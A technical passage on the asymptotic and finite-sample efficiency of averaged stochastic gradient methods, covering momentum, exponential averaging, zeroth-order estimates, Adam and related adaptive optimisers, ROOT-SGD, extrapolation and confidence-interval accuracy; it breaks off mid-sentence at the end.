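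A common choice of γ is 0.9. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Acceleration of stochastic gradient descent with momentum by averaging*, prove that the average of the iterates has the same limiting covariance as without momentum. The summing argument shows why. Adding up the first equation over k observations gives

sum of the gradients = sum of the m_j + (γ/(1 − γ)) (m_k − m₀).

Summing the second equation shows that the m_j add up to (θ₀ − θ_k)/α. Neither term grows with k, so the average gradient is of order 1/k. On a quadratic loss, the average gradient is also H(θ̄_k − θ*) + ξ̄_k, so the error of the average is again −H⁻¹ξ̄_k plus a term of order 1/k. Momentum delays each gradient's effect and spreads it over many steps, but does not change its total weight.

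With step sizes ck^(−a), Tang and colleagues obtain the Gaussian limit for any a between 0 and 1 on quadratic losses, and between 1/2 and 1 on other losses. For a constant step size on a general loss, their error bound contains a term that does not shrink with more iterations unless the batch size also grows. This term matches the bias in the coin example.

Momentum helps earlier in the run but does not improve the limiting covariance of the average. With curvatures of 1 and 100 and no noise, the best constant step without momentum shrinks the error by about 2 per cent per iteration in the long run. The best combination of step and momentum that Tang and colleagues find shrinks it by about 18 per cent. Momentum also allows longer steps: without noise, plain gradient descent on a quadratic is stable if the step α is below 2/λ_max, and momentum of 0.9 raises this limit to 38/λ_max. With noisy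 gradients, these gains require large batches.

### Tail averages and exponential averages

Many people leave the poor early iterates out of the average. Omitting a fixed number of them does not affect the limit, but omitting a fixed fraction increases the limiting covariance, because the noise is then averaged over only the remaining part of the run. An average over the last half of the iterates has a covariance of 2H⁻¹SH⁻¹/k, so it is 50 per cent efficient. Tail averages can still be better for a run of moderate length, when the starting point contributes more to the error than the noise does.

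In deep learning the exponential moving average is more common:

θ̄_k = βθ̄_{k−1} + (1 − β)θ_k,

where β is slightly below 1. Lakshmanan (2026), in *A Short Survey of Averaging Techniques in Stochastic Gradient Methods*, describes its use for stabilising training and improving performance on new data. Martens recommends a variant whose β at step k is the smaller of 1 − 1/k and a cap such as 0.99. It starts as a plain average and becomes an exponential one after a hundred steps. In Martens' judgement, this typically works much better in practice than averaging everything.

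The weights in an exponential average do not spread out as the run continues, so the error stops falling. Suppose that SGD has constant steps, a quadratic loss and fixed noise, and that the average extends over many more iterates than their correlations do. Its covariance then levels off at about

((1 − β)/(1 + β)) H⁻¹SH⁻¹.

An efficient method reaches the same covariance with (1 + β)/(1 − β) observations, which is 199 for β = 0.99 and 19,999 for β = 0.9999. The connection between averaging and Newton steps explains why the same formula applied earlier to a method with the ideal preconditioner and constant step 1 − β. In both cases, the output moves a fraction 1 − β of the way towards a noisy estimate of θ* at each observation.

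Even so, exponential averaging can remove most of the noise. In the example with curvatures 1 and 100, the excess loss of SGD with a constant step of 0.001 levelled off at about 0.027. An exponential average of the same iterates with β = 0.9999 levels off at about 0.00005, which an efficient method reaches after about 21,000 observations. This floor matters more in longer runs. For the average to remain efficient on an endless stream, β has to approach 1 as the data accumulate.

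### Gradients from function values

Sometimes a program can compute the loss but not its gradient, for example because a simulator produces the loss. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proposed a method for this case in 1952, one year after Robbins and Monro introduced theirs. In the modern version, each step draws a random direction v and evaluates the loss of the same observation at two nearby points:

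ĝ = v · (ℓ(θ + hv; x) − ℓ(θ; x))/h.

For small h, the estimate is close to vvᵀ∇ℓ(θ; x). If E[vvᵀ] is the identity matrix, it is correct on average, apart from a bias proportional to h.

Chen and colleagues prove that averaging still gives a central limit theorem if h shrinks faster than 1/√k, but with covariance H⁻¹QH⁻¹, where Q = E[vvᵀSvvᵀ]. The matrix Q exceeds S because the random direction adds noise of its own. The amount depends on the distribution of v:

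- For standard Gaussian directions, Q = 2S + tr(S)I.
- For directions spread evenly over a sphere of radius √d, Q is d/(d + 2) times the Gaussian value, so these directions are always better.
- For a coordinate axis chosen at random and scaled by √d, Q is d times the diagonal part of S.

If S is the identity, the efficiency is 1/(d + 2) for Gaussian directions and 1/d for the other two choices. With a hundred parameters, the method then needs about a hundred times as much data as SGD with exact gradients.

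The best choice of direction depends on the problem. In the example with curvatures 1 and 100, the excess loss is 53/k for Gaussian directions, 26.5/k for spherical ones and 2/k for coordinate axes. The axes give the lowest loss because they coincide with the directions of curvature. If those directions lay at 45 degrees to the axes, choosing a coordinate axis at random would give 51/k.

Evaluating the loss more times per observation recovers the lost efficiency. With m independent directions per step, the excess of Q over S falls by a factor of m. Chen and colleagues show that drawing the directions without replacement from a set of d perpendicular ones works better, and that using all d removes the excess. The method then needs d + 1 loss evaluations per observation and is as efficient as averaged SGD, as expected, since d + 1 values are enough to reconstruct the whole gradient.

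With a fixed h, the average converges to the minimiser of a smoothed loss, whose value at each point is an average of the original loss over nearby points. Jin and colleagues bound the distance between this minimiser and θ* by a multiple of h. They also claim that the covariance tends to the ordinary sandwich as h shrinks, which contradicts the formula for Gaussian directions. The claim is wrong even for a single parameter with a standard Gaussian v. In that case, the estimate tends to v²∇ℓ(θ; x) as h tends to zero. Since E[v⁴] = 3, the gradient noise has variance 3S, and the method is one third efficient however small h is.

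These results also require both evaluations to use the same observation. If each evaluation has independent noise, dividing the difference by a small h magnifies the noise, and the error falls more slowly than 1/√k. Averaging also helps in this older setting. *Weighted Means in Stochastic Approximation of Minima* (Dippon and Renz, 1997) shows that a weighted average of the iterates from longer steps has the same asymptotic mean squared error as an adaptive Newton-type method, without requiring a lower bound on the smallest curvature.

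## Adaptive methods: AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam

Averaged SGD reaches the sandwich covariance with any fixed preconditioner. The most widely used optimisers for large models build their preconditioner from past gradients, so it keeps changing throughout training. The average of the iterates still reaches the sandwich covariance if these changes shrink to zero fast enough. Adam in its usual form does not meet that condition, and the average of its iterates can converge to a point other than θ*.

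### The update rules

Write g_k for the gradient ∇ℓ(θ_{k−1}; x_k). Squares, roots and divisions below apply to each coordinate separately. AdaGrad, which John Duchi, Elad Hazan and Yoram Singer published in 2011, adds up the squared gradients and divides by the root of the sum:

v_k = v_{k−1} + g_k², θ_k = θ_{k−1} − c g_k/√v_k.

The sum grows in proportion to k, so the steps shrink as k^(−1/2). RMSProp, from a 2012 lecture by Tijmen Tieleman and Geoffrey Hinton, replaces the sum with an exponential moving average, which forgets old gradients:

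v_k = β₂v_{k−1} + (1 − β₂)g_k².

Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, adds momentum:

m_k = β₁m_{k−1} + (1 − β₁)g_k, θ_k = θ_{k−1} − η_k m̂_k/(√v̂_k + ε).

Here m̂_k = m_k/(1 − β₁^k) and v̂_k = v_k/(1 − β₂^k) correct for starting both averages at zero, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Common settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999.

Near θ*, the average squared gradient in each coordinate is the corresponding diagonal entry of S. If the model is correct and F is diagonal, the preconditioner therefore approaches F^(−1/2), whereas the natural gradient uses F⁻¹. In the example with curvatures 1 and 100, this reduces the ratio of the curvatures from 100 to 10. With steps of c/k and the best c, about 0.65, the last iterate has an excess loss of about 2.5/k. This is well below the 15.4/k of plain SGD, but reaching the bound of 1/k still requires averaging.

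### Isolating the preconditioner

Let C_{k−1} be a preconditioner built only from observations before the k-th, and let G_k = (C_{k−1}H)⁻¹, which is the identity for the ideal preconditioner. As before, e_j is the error of the j-th iterate and ξ_j is the gradient noise. Let u_j be the amount by which the mean gradient differs from He_{j−1}. The update is then

e_j = e_{j−1} − η_jC_{j−1}(He_{j−1} + u_j + ξ_j).

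An and Huo multiply this equation by G_j/η_j. Because G_jC_{j−1} = H⁻¹, the preconditioner disappears from the noise term:

e_{j−1} = G_j(e_{j−1} − e_j)/η_j − H⁻¹u_j − H⁻¹ξ_j.

Averaging over the first k observations gives

θ̄_k − θ* = −H⁻¹ξ̄_k − H⁻¹ū_k + R_k.

The first term has the sandwich covariance, and the second is the curvature error that vanishes at the 1/√k scale if the step exponent a exceeds 1/2. All explicit dependence on the preconditioner is in the remainder R_k. It contains two boundary terms and the sum

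(1/k) Σ (G_{j+1}/η_{j+1} − G_j/η_j) e_j.

If G never changes, this is the sum from the proof for plain averaging, and it is negligible. A moving preconditioner adds terms of the form (G_{j+1} − G_j)e_j/η_j. Suppose that G stays bounded and changes by at most a multiple of j^(−β) at step j. (This β is separate from Adam's β₁ and β₂.) With e_j of order j^(−a/2) and 1/η_j of order j^a, each new term is of order j^(a/2−β). After summing, √k·R_k is of order k^((a+1)/2−β), which vanishes if

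β > (a + 1)/2.

For a = 3/4, the changes must shrink faster than k^(−0.875). They need not add up to a finite total, so the preconditioner need not converge. For example, G_k = 2 + sin(log k) keeps swinging between 1 and 3, but more and more slowly, changing by only about 1/k per step. Earlier central limit theorems for preconditioned methods would exclude it because they assume that the preconditioner has a limit.

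### How sharp the threshold is

An and Huo also show that no argument based only on these orders of magnitude can lower the threshold. They construct errors that alternate in sign and a sequence G whose changes alternate in the same pattern. Every product in the sum is then positive, so the terms do not cancel and √k·R_k does not tend to zero when β ≤ (a + 1)/2.

No optimiser produced these sequences. In a real run, neighbouring iterates differ by order k^(−a), much less than their distance from θ*, which is of order k^(−a/2), so the errors can't change sign at every step. An and Huo leave open whether the link between the preconditioner and the iterates allows a lower threshold for actual algorithms. A calculation below suggests that it sometimes does.

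### Variants with growing memory

The theorem covers preconditioners that average their inputs with a weight of c/k on the newest one, where c is at most 1:

Q_k = (1 − c/k)Q_{k−1} + (c/k)W_k.

Each update changes Q by an amount of order 1/k, so β = 1, which exceeds the threshold for every a below 1. An and Huo apply this to three methods.

- In their AdaGrad variant, W_k is g_kg_kᵀ plus a small multiple of the identity, and the preconditioner is Q^(−1/2).
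- Their RMSProp variant keeps only the diagonal of that matrix.
- In their online Newton variant, W_k is a noisy Hessian and the preconditioner is Q⁻¹.

With step sizes ck^(−a), all three averages have the sandwich covariance. The proof also assumes a strongly convex expected loss and some conditions on the gradients' moments.

The published algorithms differ from these variants, though AdaGrad is close. Dividing its sum of squares by k gives the diagonal variant with c = 1, so its steps correspond to a = 1/2, just outside the permitted range. Multiplying AdaGrad's step by k^(1/2−a), with a slightly above 1/2, moves it into the range. RMSProp and Adam with constant β₂ differ more, because the fluctuations in their preconditioners do not shrink over time.

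The preconditioner still affects how soon the average reaches its limit, because R_k grows with the size of G. If the largest curvature is 1 and the smallest is 1/κ, the largest eigenvalue of G tends to κ for plain SGD and to 1 for online Newton. For full-matrix AdaGrad on a correct model, it is about √κ.

An and Huo did not find this advantage in their simulations, which were linear regressions with 5, 20 and 50 parameters and κ of at most 5.5. After five million observations, the mean squared error of every method, including plain averaged SGD, was between 1.00 and 1.19 times the sandwich value. Nominal 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value between 92 and 95 per cent of the time. But in one set of runs with 50 parameters and only 200,000 observations, the error ratio was 1.39 for plain SGD, 1.55 for the RMSProp variant, 1.68 for AdaGrad and 2.40 for online Newton. An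 and Huo suggest that estimating a full matrix adds error early in the run. Preconditioning could also bring little improvement with κ this small.

All these runs used a preconditioner built from the inputs, through xxᵀ, instead of from the gradients, so they test the theory of slowly changing preconditioners but not AdaGrad or RMSProp as people use them.

### What constant memory costs

A calculation with one parameter shows roughly how much efficiency a permanently fluctuating preconditioner loses. Assume that C_{j−1} uses only observations before the j-th. Late in the run, the preconditioner fluctuates quickly around its mean C̄, while the error changes slowly because the steps are short. Summing the updates then gives

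θ̄_k − θ* ≈ −H⁻¹ · average of (C_{j−1}/C̄)ξ_j.

The average gives each observation's noise a random weight C, which multiplies the sandwich variance by E[C²]/C̄². With Gaussian gradients, this raises the variance by only 0.025 per cent when β₂ = 0.999 and by about 1.3 per cent when β₂ = 0.95. The increase is permanent, but few people would notice it.

The calculation also suggests that the threshold is stricter than necessary. If RMSProp gives the newest squared gradient a weight of k^(−1/2), its preconditioner changes by about k^(−1/2) per step, which is too fast for the theorem to apply. But the fluctuations around C̄ shrink to zero, so the calculation still predicts the sandwich covariance.

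An and Huo tested constant weights of 0.5 and 0.999 on the newest input. The second corresponds to β₂ = 0.001, so the preconditioner depends almost entirely on the newest input. With a = 0.7, the scaled remainder √k·‖R_k‖ stayed nearly flat for both weights but fell as k^(−0.21) for the variant with growing memory. At five million observations, the remainder was three to five times larger with constant memory than with growing memory, but the confidence intervals still had about 95 per cent coverage. This is consistent with the calculation for one parameter with their inputs and regularisation, where even the shorter memory raises the variance by only about 5 per cent, which would reduce coverage to 94.4 per cent.

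### Adding momentum

An and Huo's decomposition fails with momentum because each update depends on all past gradients. If the noise and curvature terms keep their earlier form, the remainder is H⁻¹ times the average gradient, as it was for constant momentum. The proof has to show that the average gradient goes to zero faster than 1/√k.

An and Huo (2026), in *A Polyak–Ruppert Central Limit Theorem for SA-Adam with Momentum*, prove this for a version of Adam whose memories grow during the run:

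β₁ = 1 − c₁k^(−b) and β₂ = 1 − c₂/k,

with b strictly between a and 1. Write ρ_j for the weight 1 − β₁ at step j.

1. The errors and the momentum together form a vector of length 2d, which follows a linear recursion near θ*. Its mean squares are of order k^(−a) for the errors and k^(−b) for the momentum.
2. Solving the momentum update for the gradient gives g_j = m_{j−1} + (m_j − m_{j−1})/ρ_j. Summing over j leaves the sum of the past m_j and terms of the same order as m_k/ρ_k, which is k^(b/2).
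3. Apart from the bias correction, each m_j is C_{j−1}⁻¹(θ_{j−1} − θ_j)/η_j, so the sum of the m_j is of order k^(a/2), as in the proof for plain averaging.
4. The average gradient is therefore of order k^(b/2−1), which is smaller than 1/√k if b is below 1.

The average of the iterates then has the sandwich covariance for any preconditioner that stays within the limits on its size and rate of change. The theorem assumes bounded gradients, iterates that stay near θ*, and a mean fourth power of the error of order k^(−2a). It does not prove that Adam reaches the neighbourhood of θ* from a distant start.

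If the momentum memory grows in proportion to k (b = 1), its last value leaves an error of order 1/√k. With one parameter and H = S = 1, the limiting variance is

1 + 1/(2c₁ − 1 − a)

instead of 1, provided that c₁ exceeds (1 + a)/2. For c₁ = 1 and a = 0.7, it is 4.33, an efficiency of 23 per cent. With c₁ = 10, the variance would be only 1.05, because the memory is a smaller fraction of the run. Below b = 1 the limit is always 1, but the approach can be slow. With c₁ = 1, An and Huo's exact calculations give variances of 1.02 for b = 0.75 and 1.31 for b = 0.95 after a hundred million observations.

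They also simulated a nine-parameter regression, using inputs from a diabetes data set and artificial outputs. Over a thousand runs of a hundred million observations each, joint 95 per cent confidence regions contained the true parameters in 94.2 per cent of runs with their version of Adam and 94.7 per cent with plain averaged SGD, a difference within sampling error.

This version of Adam is quite different from the usual one. With b = 0.75 and c₁ = 1, its momentum averages over about 32,000 gradients after a million observations, whereas a constant β₁ of 0.9 averages over about ten. It also divides by the square root of v_{k−1}, which excludes the current gradient. An and Huo leave the case of constant β₁ and β₂ as an open problem.

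### Weight decay

Weight decay pulls the parameters towards zero at rate λ. The coupled form adds λθ to the gradient before Adam processes it, so the method minimises L(θ) + ½λ‖θ‖². An and Huo's theorem applies directly, with H and S evaluated at the minimiser of this penalised loss. For small λ, that minimiser differs from θ* by an amount proportional to λ, so the method remains efficient for θ* only if λ shrinks faster than 1/√k.

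AdamW, which Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter introduced, instead subtracts η_kλθ directly from the parameters, without preconditioning it. With a fixed preconditioner C, it settles where C∇L(θ) + λθ = 0, which is the minimiser of L(θ) + ½λθᵀC⁻¹θ, so the target depends on the preconditioner. In the example with curvatures 1 and 100, if λ = 0.01 and C = H^(−1/2), decoupled decay shrinks the two parameters by about 1 and 0.1 per cent, while coupled decay shrinks them by about 1 and 0.01 per cent. An and Huo leave open the limiting distribution for decoupled decay when the preconditioner keeps changing.

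### Where ordinary Adam converges

With constant β₁ and β₂, Adam may converge to the wrong point even when its steps shrink properly. *Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the squared loss ‖θ − x‖² and data that take only two values. Adam converges to the minimiser for every batch size if and only if the data are symmetrically distributed, which means that the two values must be equally likely if both can occur. Plain SGD converges to the minimiser whatever their probabilities.

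The error arises because v_k includes the current gradient. Suppose a coin gives a 1 with probability 0.1, and Adam estimates this probability by minimising the loss (x − θ)²/2. A 1 produces a large gradient, but that gradient also increases v_k, which shortens the step. The 0s produce small gradients that hardly affect v_k. Adam therefore gives too little weight to the 1s and underestimates the probability.

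An expansion for β₂ close to 1 and negligible ε gives the size of the error. If the data have variance σ² and third central moment κ₃, then

limit of Adam − θ* ≈ −[(1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)/(1 − β₁β₂)] · κ₃/(2σ²).

With the common settings, the estimate for this coin tends to about 0.0996 instead of 0.1. The difference equals the standard deviation of an efficient estimate after about 570,000 tosses. After that, k times the mean squared error grows without limit, so the efficiency tends to zero. Dereich and colleagues also list β₂ = 0.95 among the common choices. With that value, the difference is roughly 0.01, comparable to the standard deviation of an efficient estimate after a thousand tosses.

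The error matters much less with large batches, because the average of many gradients is less skewed. For batches of m observations, the formula has an extra factor of 1/m. With β₂ = 0.999 and batches of a thousand, the bias would equal the standard deviation only after about 570 billion tosses. Dereich and colleagues prove a more general bound for strongly convex problems with bounded data, assuming that Adam's iterates stay bounded. For large enough batches, the part of the error that further steps cannot remove is at most a multiple of (1 − β₂)/m.

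Dividing by the square root of v_{k−1}, as An and Huo do, removes the leading bias if there is no momentum. With β₁ = 0.9, it removes only a tenth of that bias, because m_k still contains older gradients that also enter v_{k−1}. Letting β₂ approach 1 reduces the bias more. In An and Huo's schedule, the bias at step k is at most of order 1/k, and its average over the run is negligible compared with 1/√k.

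### A central limit theorem for constant β₁ and β₂

Dereich and Jentzen (2026), in *Central limit theorem for the averaged Adam optimizer*, prove a limit theorem for the case An and Huo left open. Their theorem covers constant β₁ and β₂ with β₁² < β₂, which the common settings satisfy. For smooth problems, it allows step sizes of ck^(−a) with a between 1/2 and 1, as for averaged SGD. The limit is centred at a point θ° where Adam's average update is zero, and the theorem applies only to runs that converge to that point.

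To define the average update at θ, hold θ fixed while m and v settle into their long-run behaviour, then average the steps that Adam would take, each divided by η. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of this average at θ°. Then √k times the error of the averaged iterates, measured from θ°, tends to a Gaussian with covariance

J⁻¹ΓJ⁻ᵀ.

Successive Adam updates are correlated because they share past gradients, and Γ is their covariance with these correlations included. Dereich and Jentzen add to each update the change in its expected effect on future updates. The corrected updates have mean zero given the past, so a standard central limit theorem applies.

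This covariance generally differs from the sandwich covariance, even for symmetric data with θ° = θ*. The difference is clearest in the limit of very short memory, with β₁ = 0 and β₂ close to 0. Adam then divides each gradient by its own absolute value, which leaves only the sign. With squared loss, it behaves like SGD on the absolute error, so its variance is higher than the sandwich variance of squared loss on Gaussian data and lower on double-exponential data.

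This does not contradict the lower bound of Duchi and Ruan, which requires an estimator to follow θ* when the data distribution changes slightly. Adam does not meet this requirement, because a small change that skews the data moves its limit away from the minimiser.

With longer memory, the covariance approaches the sandwich covariance. For β₂ = 0.999 and no momentum, an expansion gives a variance 0.025 per cent above the sandwich value for Gaussian data and about 0.2 per cent below it for double-exponential data. Under the common settings, Adam's efficiency is therefore more at risk from its limit point than from its covariance.

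The condition that Adam converges may not hold when training a deep network. Dereich and Jentzen report from earlier experiments that averaging the iterates over the whole run reduced the error on strongly convex problems but not in deep networks. They attribute this to the tendency of a network's parameters to drift towards infinity, which makes an average that includes old iterates lag behind. Averages of the last thousand iterates, or exponential averages, often did better than the unaveraged method.

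### Optimisers for weight matrices

An and Huo's argument for Adam does not require a diagonal preconditioner, and they extend it to a full-matrix version. Shampoo multiplies the gradient of a weight matrix on both sides by inverse roots of accumulated second moments. The same reasoning should apply to it if the weight on each new gradient falls as 1/k and the resulting preconditioner stays bounded. SOAP runs Adam in the coordinates defined by Shampoo's matrices, so with constant memory it can have the same bias as Adam.

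Muon replaces the momentum matrix with an approximation to the nearest orthogonal matrix, which discards the singular values. For a matrix with a single entry, this leaves only the sign of the momentum. If the gradient noise is skewed, the average step can then be nonzero at θ*, so Muon with constant momentum can also settle at a point other than θ*.

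## How much data is needed before the bound matters

Fisher efficiency describes the error as k grows without limit, but every run stops at some finite k, and the starting point may still account for most of the error by then. For averaged SGD with a constant step α, a quadratic loss and fixed gradient noise, the expected excess loss in a long run is approximately

tr(H⁻¹S)/(2k) + ‖H^(−1/2)e₀‖²/(2α²k²),

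where e₀ is the error at the start. The first part, due to the gradient noise, is the limit already derived for averaging. The second, the starting-point term, is what the starting error leaves behind in the average. A fixed preconditioner B⁻¹ affects only this second term, where it replaces e₀ with Be₀. Two methods can therefore have the same limit and need very different amounts of data to get near it.

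### Two million observations or two hundred

In the correctly specified model with curvatures 1 and 100, starting at a distance of 10 from θ* along the flat direction gives an initial excess loss of 50. The noise part is d/(2k) = 1/k.

Plain SGD with a step of 1/200 multiplies the starting error by 1 − 1/200 at each observation, so the average of the first k iterates is off by about 10 × 200/k = 2,000/k. The starting-point term is half the square of this, 2,000,000/k², which exceeds the noise part for the first two million observations. With B = H and a step of 1/2, each observation halves the starting error. The average is then off by 20/k, and the starting-point term is 200/k², which falls below the noise part after 200 observations. After 10,000 observations, the excess loss is about 200 times the bound for plain averaged SGD and 2 per cent above the bound for the preconditioned method.

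At the crossover, the total is still twice the bound. Getting within 1 per cent of the bound takes 200 million observations without the preconditioner and 20,000 with it.

Martens proves an upper bound with both parts twice as large, so the crossovers are the same. The theorem requires α to be below 1/(2λ_max), which is 1/200 here. SGD remains stable with somewhat longer steps, and a step of 1/100 would lower the crossover to 500,000. The direction of the starting error also matters. A start 10 away in the steep direction has an excess loss of 5,000, a hundred times more, but its starting-point term is only 20,000/k² for either method.

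Martens expects the starting-point term to matter more than the noise in many applications, because people often stop training long before the noise dominates.

### Discarding the early iterates

Most of this delay comes from the averaging. After 2,000 observations, the starting error in the SGD iterate has shrunk from 10 to about 0.0004, but the average still includes all the early iterates. Leaving the first 2,000 iterates out of the average reduces the starting-point term from 2,000,000/k² to about 0.004/k². Because the average then covers fewer iterates, the excess loss is about 10 per cent above the bound at 20,000 observations and 1 per cent above it at 200,000.

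The number to discard should be several times 1/(αλ_min), but λ_min is usually unknown. Discarding the first half of the run is safer but doubles the noise part. In this example, averaging the last half is still better than averaging the whole run for runs shorter than two million observations.

The 1/k² formula overestimates the starting point's contribution in very flat directions, because an error there hardly affects the loss. Maximising the exact expression over the curvature shows that the starting point never adds more than about 0.2‖e₀‖²/(αk). Theorems for least squares reflect both regimes. *Notes on least-squares, part I* (2016) presents a 2013 result by Francis Bach and Eric Moulines for constant steps, with an optimal noise term and a separate term for the starting point. Frostig and colleagues credit later papers by Bach with Aymeric Dieuleveut and with Alexandre Défossez for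 showing that the starting point's effect falls as 1/k².

### Averaged SGD on other losses

When the loss isn't quadratic, theorems typically bound the mean squared error by

tr(H⁻¹SH⁻¹)/k + C·k^(−r), with r above 1.

The first term is the sandwich limit with its exact constant, and C depends on the problem and the starting point. Bach and Moulines proved such a bound in 2011 for strongly convex losses, meaning the curvature of the expected loss stays above a positive constant everywhere. With step sizes proportional to k^(−2/3), their remainder is of order k^(−7/6).

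*Optimal Non-Asymptotic Bound of the Ruppert-Polyak Averaging Without Strong Convexity* (Gadat and Panloup, 2017) improves this to k^(−5/4) with steps proportional to k^(−3/4), under weaker assumptions about the noise. For steps proportional to k^(−a), its r is the smaller of a + 1/2 and 2 − a. The two are equal at a = 3/4, where r is largest. These limits come from the effects that make averaging fail at a = 1/2 and a = 1.

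They replace strong convexity with the condition that the mean fourth power of the SGD iterates' error is at most a constant times the square of the current step size. They prove that this holds for some losses whose gradient levels off far from θ*, including those of logistic regression and quantile estimation. H must still be invertible, and the noise covariance must vary smoothly with θ.

These theorems give the exponent r but no usable value of C, and the exponent alone can be misleading. In the example with curvatures 1 and 100, the starting-point term is 2,000,000/k². It falls faster than k^(−5/4) but stays larger until k reaches about 250 million.

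### Streaming variance reduction

Frostig and colleagues designed a one-pass method whose dependence on the start vanishes faster than any power of k. Streaming SVRG adapts the stochastic variance reduced gradient method, which Rie Johnson and Tong Zhang developed for stored data. It works in stages:

1. Fix the current parameters as a reference point θ̃, and average the gradients of a batch of new observations there. Call the result ĝ.
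2. For each further observation x, step against ∇ℓ(θ; x) − ∇ℓ(θ̃; x) + ĝ.
3. After a random number of such steps, up to a fixed maximum, take the current parameters as the next reference point and draw a batch b times as large.

A quadratic loss with fixed noise shows why this method is efficient. The noise in x cancels between the two gradients in step 2, which leaves H(θ − θ*) plus the average noise of the batch. The inner steps are therefore noiseless gradient descent towards the empirical risk minimiser of the batch. Each batch is b times as large as the one before, so the last contains about 1 − 1/b of all the data, and a large b wastes little data. If b grows during the run, the ratio of the method's excess loss to that of the empirical risk minimiser tends to 1.

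The theorem requires a strongly convex expected loss and a limit L on the curvature of each observation's loss. For losses that are not quadratic, it also requires limits on how fast the curvature changes and how heavy the tails of the gradient noise are. The method needs gradients at two different points for each observation, so it can't be used where each observation allows only one evaluation. Averaging the batch is easy to spread over many machines and accounts for most of the computation in later stages.

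According to Frostig and colleagues, the guarantee for least squares becomes meaningful once k exceeds a constant times L/λ_min. With the smallest settings the theorem permits, that constant is 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, and at that threshold the bound is still more than five times the benchmark. They did not try to optimise the constants, so these figures reflect the proof more than how the algorithm would perform.

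### ROOT-SGD

Li, Mou and colleagues (2022), in *ROOT-SGD*, use a similar correction without separate batches. Their method keeps an estimate v of the gradient and updates it with every observation:

v_k = ∇ℓ(θ_{k−1}; x_k) + ((k − 1)/k)(v_{k−1} − ∇ℓ(θ_{k−2}; x_k)), θ_k = θ_{k−1} − ηv_k.

For a quadratic loss with fixed noise, v_k equals He_{k−1} + ξ̄_k, where ξ̄_k is the average noise of all k observations. This follows by induction. Substituting the formula for v_{k−1} cancels the terms in He_{k−2}, and the weights 1/k and (k − 1)/k combine the new noise with the old average. So ROOT-SGD performs gradient descent on the average loss of all the data seen so far, without storing them. The last iterate follows the empirical risk minimiser, so the iterates need no averaging, and the starting error shrinks exponentially. In the example with curvatures 1 and 100 and a step of 1/200, the starting-point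 term falls below 1/k after about 1,100 observations.

In general the noise varies with θ, so the cancellation is only approximate. Li and colleagues hold θ fixed at first while v accumulates an accurate gradient estimate, then restart the method several times to remove the effect of the starting point. They prove that the mean squared error is tr(H⁻¹SH⁻¹)/k plus a remainder of order k^(−3/2), up to logarithms, and that no method can improve the remainder's order in a natural class of problems. The error bound assumes strong convexity, a Hessian that changes at most in proportion to the distance from θ*, and gradient noise that varies smoothly with θ and has finite fourth moments. For the Gaussian limit, the Hessian only has to be continuous at θ*.

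They describe the sample size requirement as mild, of order L/μ + ℓ²/μ², where L and μ are the largest and smallest curvatures of the expected loss and ℓ measures how fast the noise changes with θ. As with streaming SVRG, this expression omits large constants that appear in the proof. In the running example, the schedule in their theorem would use about 206 million observations on restarts before the final run began, although the idealised calculation suggests that about a thousand would be enough.

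### Extrapolating from two step sizes

Richardson–Romberg extrapolation removes the leading part of the bias that constant steps cause when the loss isn't quadratic. The extrapolated estimate is twice the average from a run with step α minus the average from a run with step 2α. For the coin with probability 0.1, steps of 0.1 and 0.2 give biases of about −0.02 and −0.04 in log-odds, so doubling the first and subtracting the second leaves a bias close to zero.

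Both runs should use the same observations, so that the main noise term is identical in the two averages and appears once in the combination. With independent data for each run, the variance would be 4 + 1 = 5 times as large.

Sheshukova, Belomestny and colleagues (2024) analyse this method in *Nonasymptotic Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent with the Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation*. They use a step size of k^(−1/2), so k must be chosen in advance. For strongly convex losses with bounded third and fourth derivatives, they show that the root mean squared error is at most the optimal term plus a remainder of order k^(−3/4). They equate this with the rate of ROOT-SGD, but the ROOT-SGD remainder of k^(−3/2) is for the squared error. Squaring their bound gives a larger cross term, of order k^(−5/4), so ROOT-SGD has the stronger guarantee.

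Their estimator also discards the first half of the data, which makes it only 50 per cent efficient. They point out that this changes the leading term only by a constant factor, but Fisher efficiency depends on that constant. With these steps, discarding a few multiples of √k·log k observations should be enough, and that would be a negligible share of a long run.

The paper's one experiment can't show the benefit of extrapolation. It minimises θ² + cos θ with symmetric Gaussian noise, so by symmetry the ordinary average has no long-run bias for extrapolation to remove, whatever the step size.

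The table compares the guaranteed remainders. Its last column shows how much more data it takes to make the remainder ten times smaller relative to the leading term, ignoring logarithms.

| Method | Steps | Remainder | Data needed for a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged SGD (Bach and Moulines) | k^(−2/3) | k^(−7/6) | 1,000,000 times |
| Averaged SGD (Gadat and Panloup) | k^(−3/4) | k^(−5/4) | 10,000 times |
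| Extrapolation (Sheshukova and colleagues) | constant, about k^(−1/2) | k^(−5/4) | 10,000 times |
| ROOT-SGD (Li and colleagues) | constant, about k^(−1/2) | k^(−3/2) | 100 times |
| Empirical risk minimiser (Frostig and colleagues) | none | k^(−3/2) | 100 times |

The last row concerns the excess loss, and the other rows concern the squared parameter error. All are upper bounds, so a method may do better than its bound.

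### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval usually relies on the error being nearly Gaussian, so its accuracy depends on how fast the error's distribution approaches a Gaussian. For averaged SGD, the bound quoted earlier on the discrepancy from the Gaussian limit falls at best as k^(−1/4), when a = 3/4. *Lower Bounds on Inference Complexity for Polyak-Ruppert Averaged Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) shows that this rate cannot be improved in general, by constructing a smooth, strongly convex loss with one parameter for which the discrepancy is of order k^(1/2−a) + k^(a−1). No choice of a makes this smaller than order k^(−1/4), so reaching a discrepancy of ε takes on the order of ε⁻⁴ observations.

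The rate is better if the gradient is linear in θ, as in least squares. Avetisyan and colleagues report a bound of k^(−1/3) with a = 2/3 in *Improved Central Limit Theorem and Bootstrap Approximations for Linear Stochastic Approximation* (2025). The discrepancy for an ordinary sample mean falls as k^(−1/2). If all the constants were 1, getting within one percentage point of the nominal coverage would take 10,000 observations for the sample mean, a million for the linear case and a hundred million for general averaged SGD. *Improved Berry-Esseen bounds for multivariate nonlinear statistics in convex distance* (2026) extends such bounds to nonsmooth problems, for the part of the error along the tangent directions.

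The coin with probability 0.1 shows where the two terms come from. With steps of ck^(−3/4) in log-odds, two things are slightly wrong in a long run:

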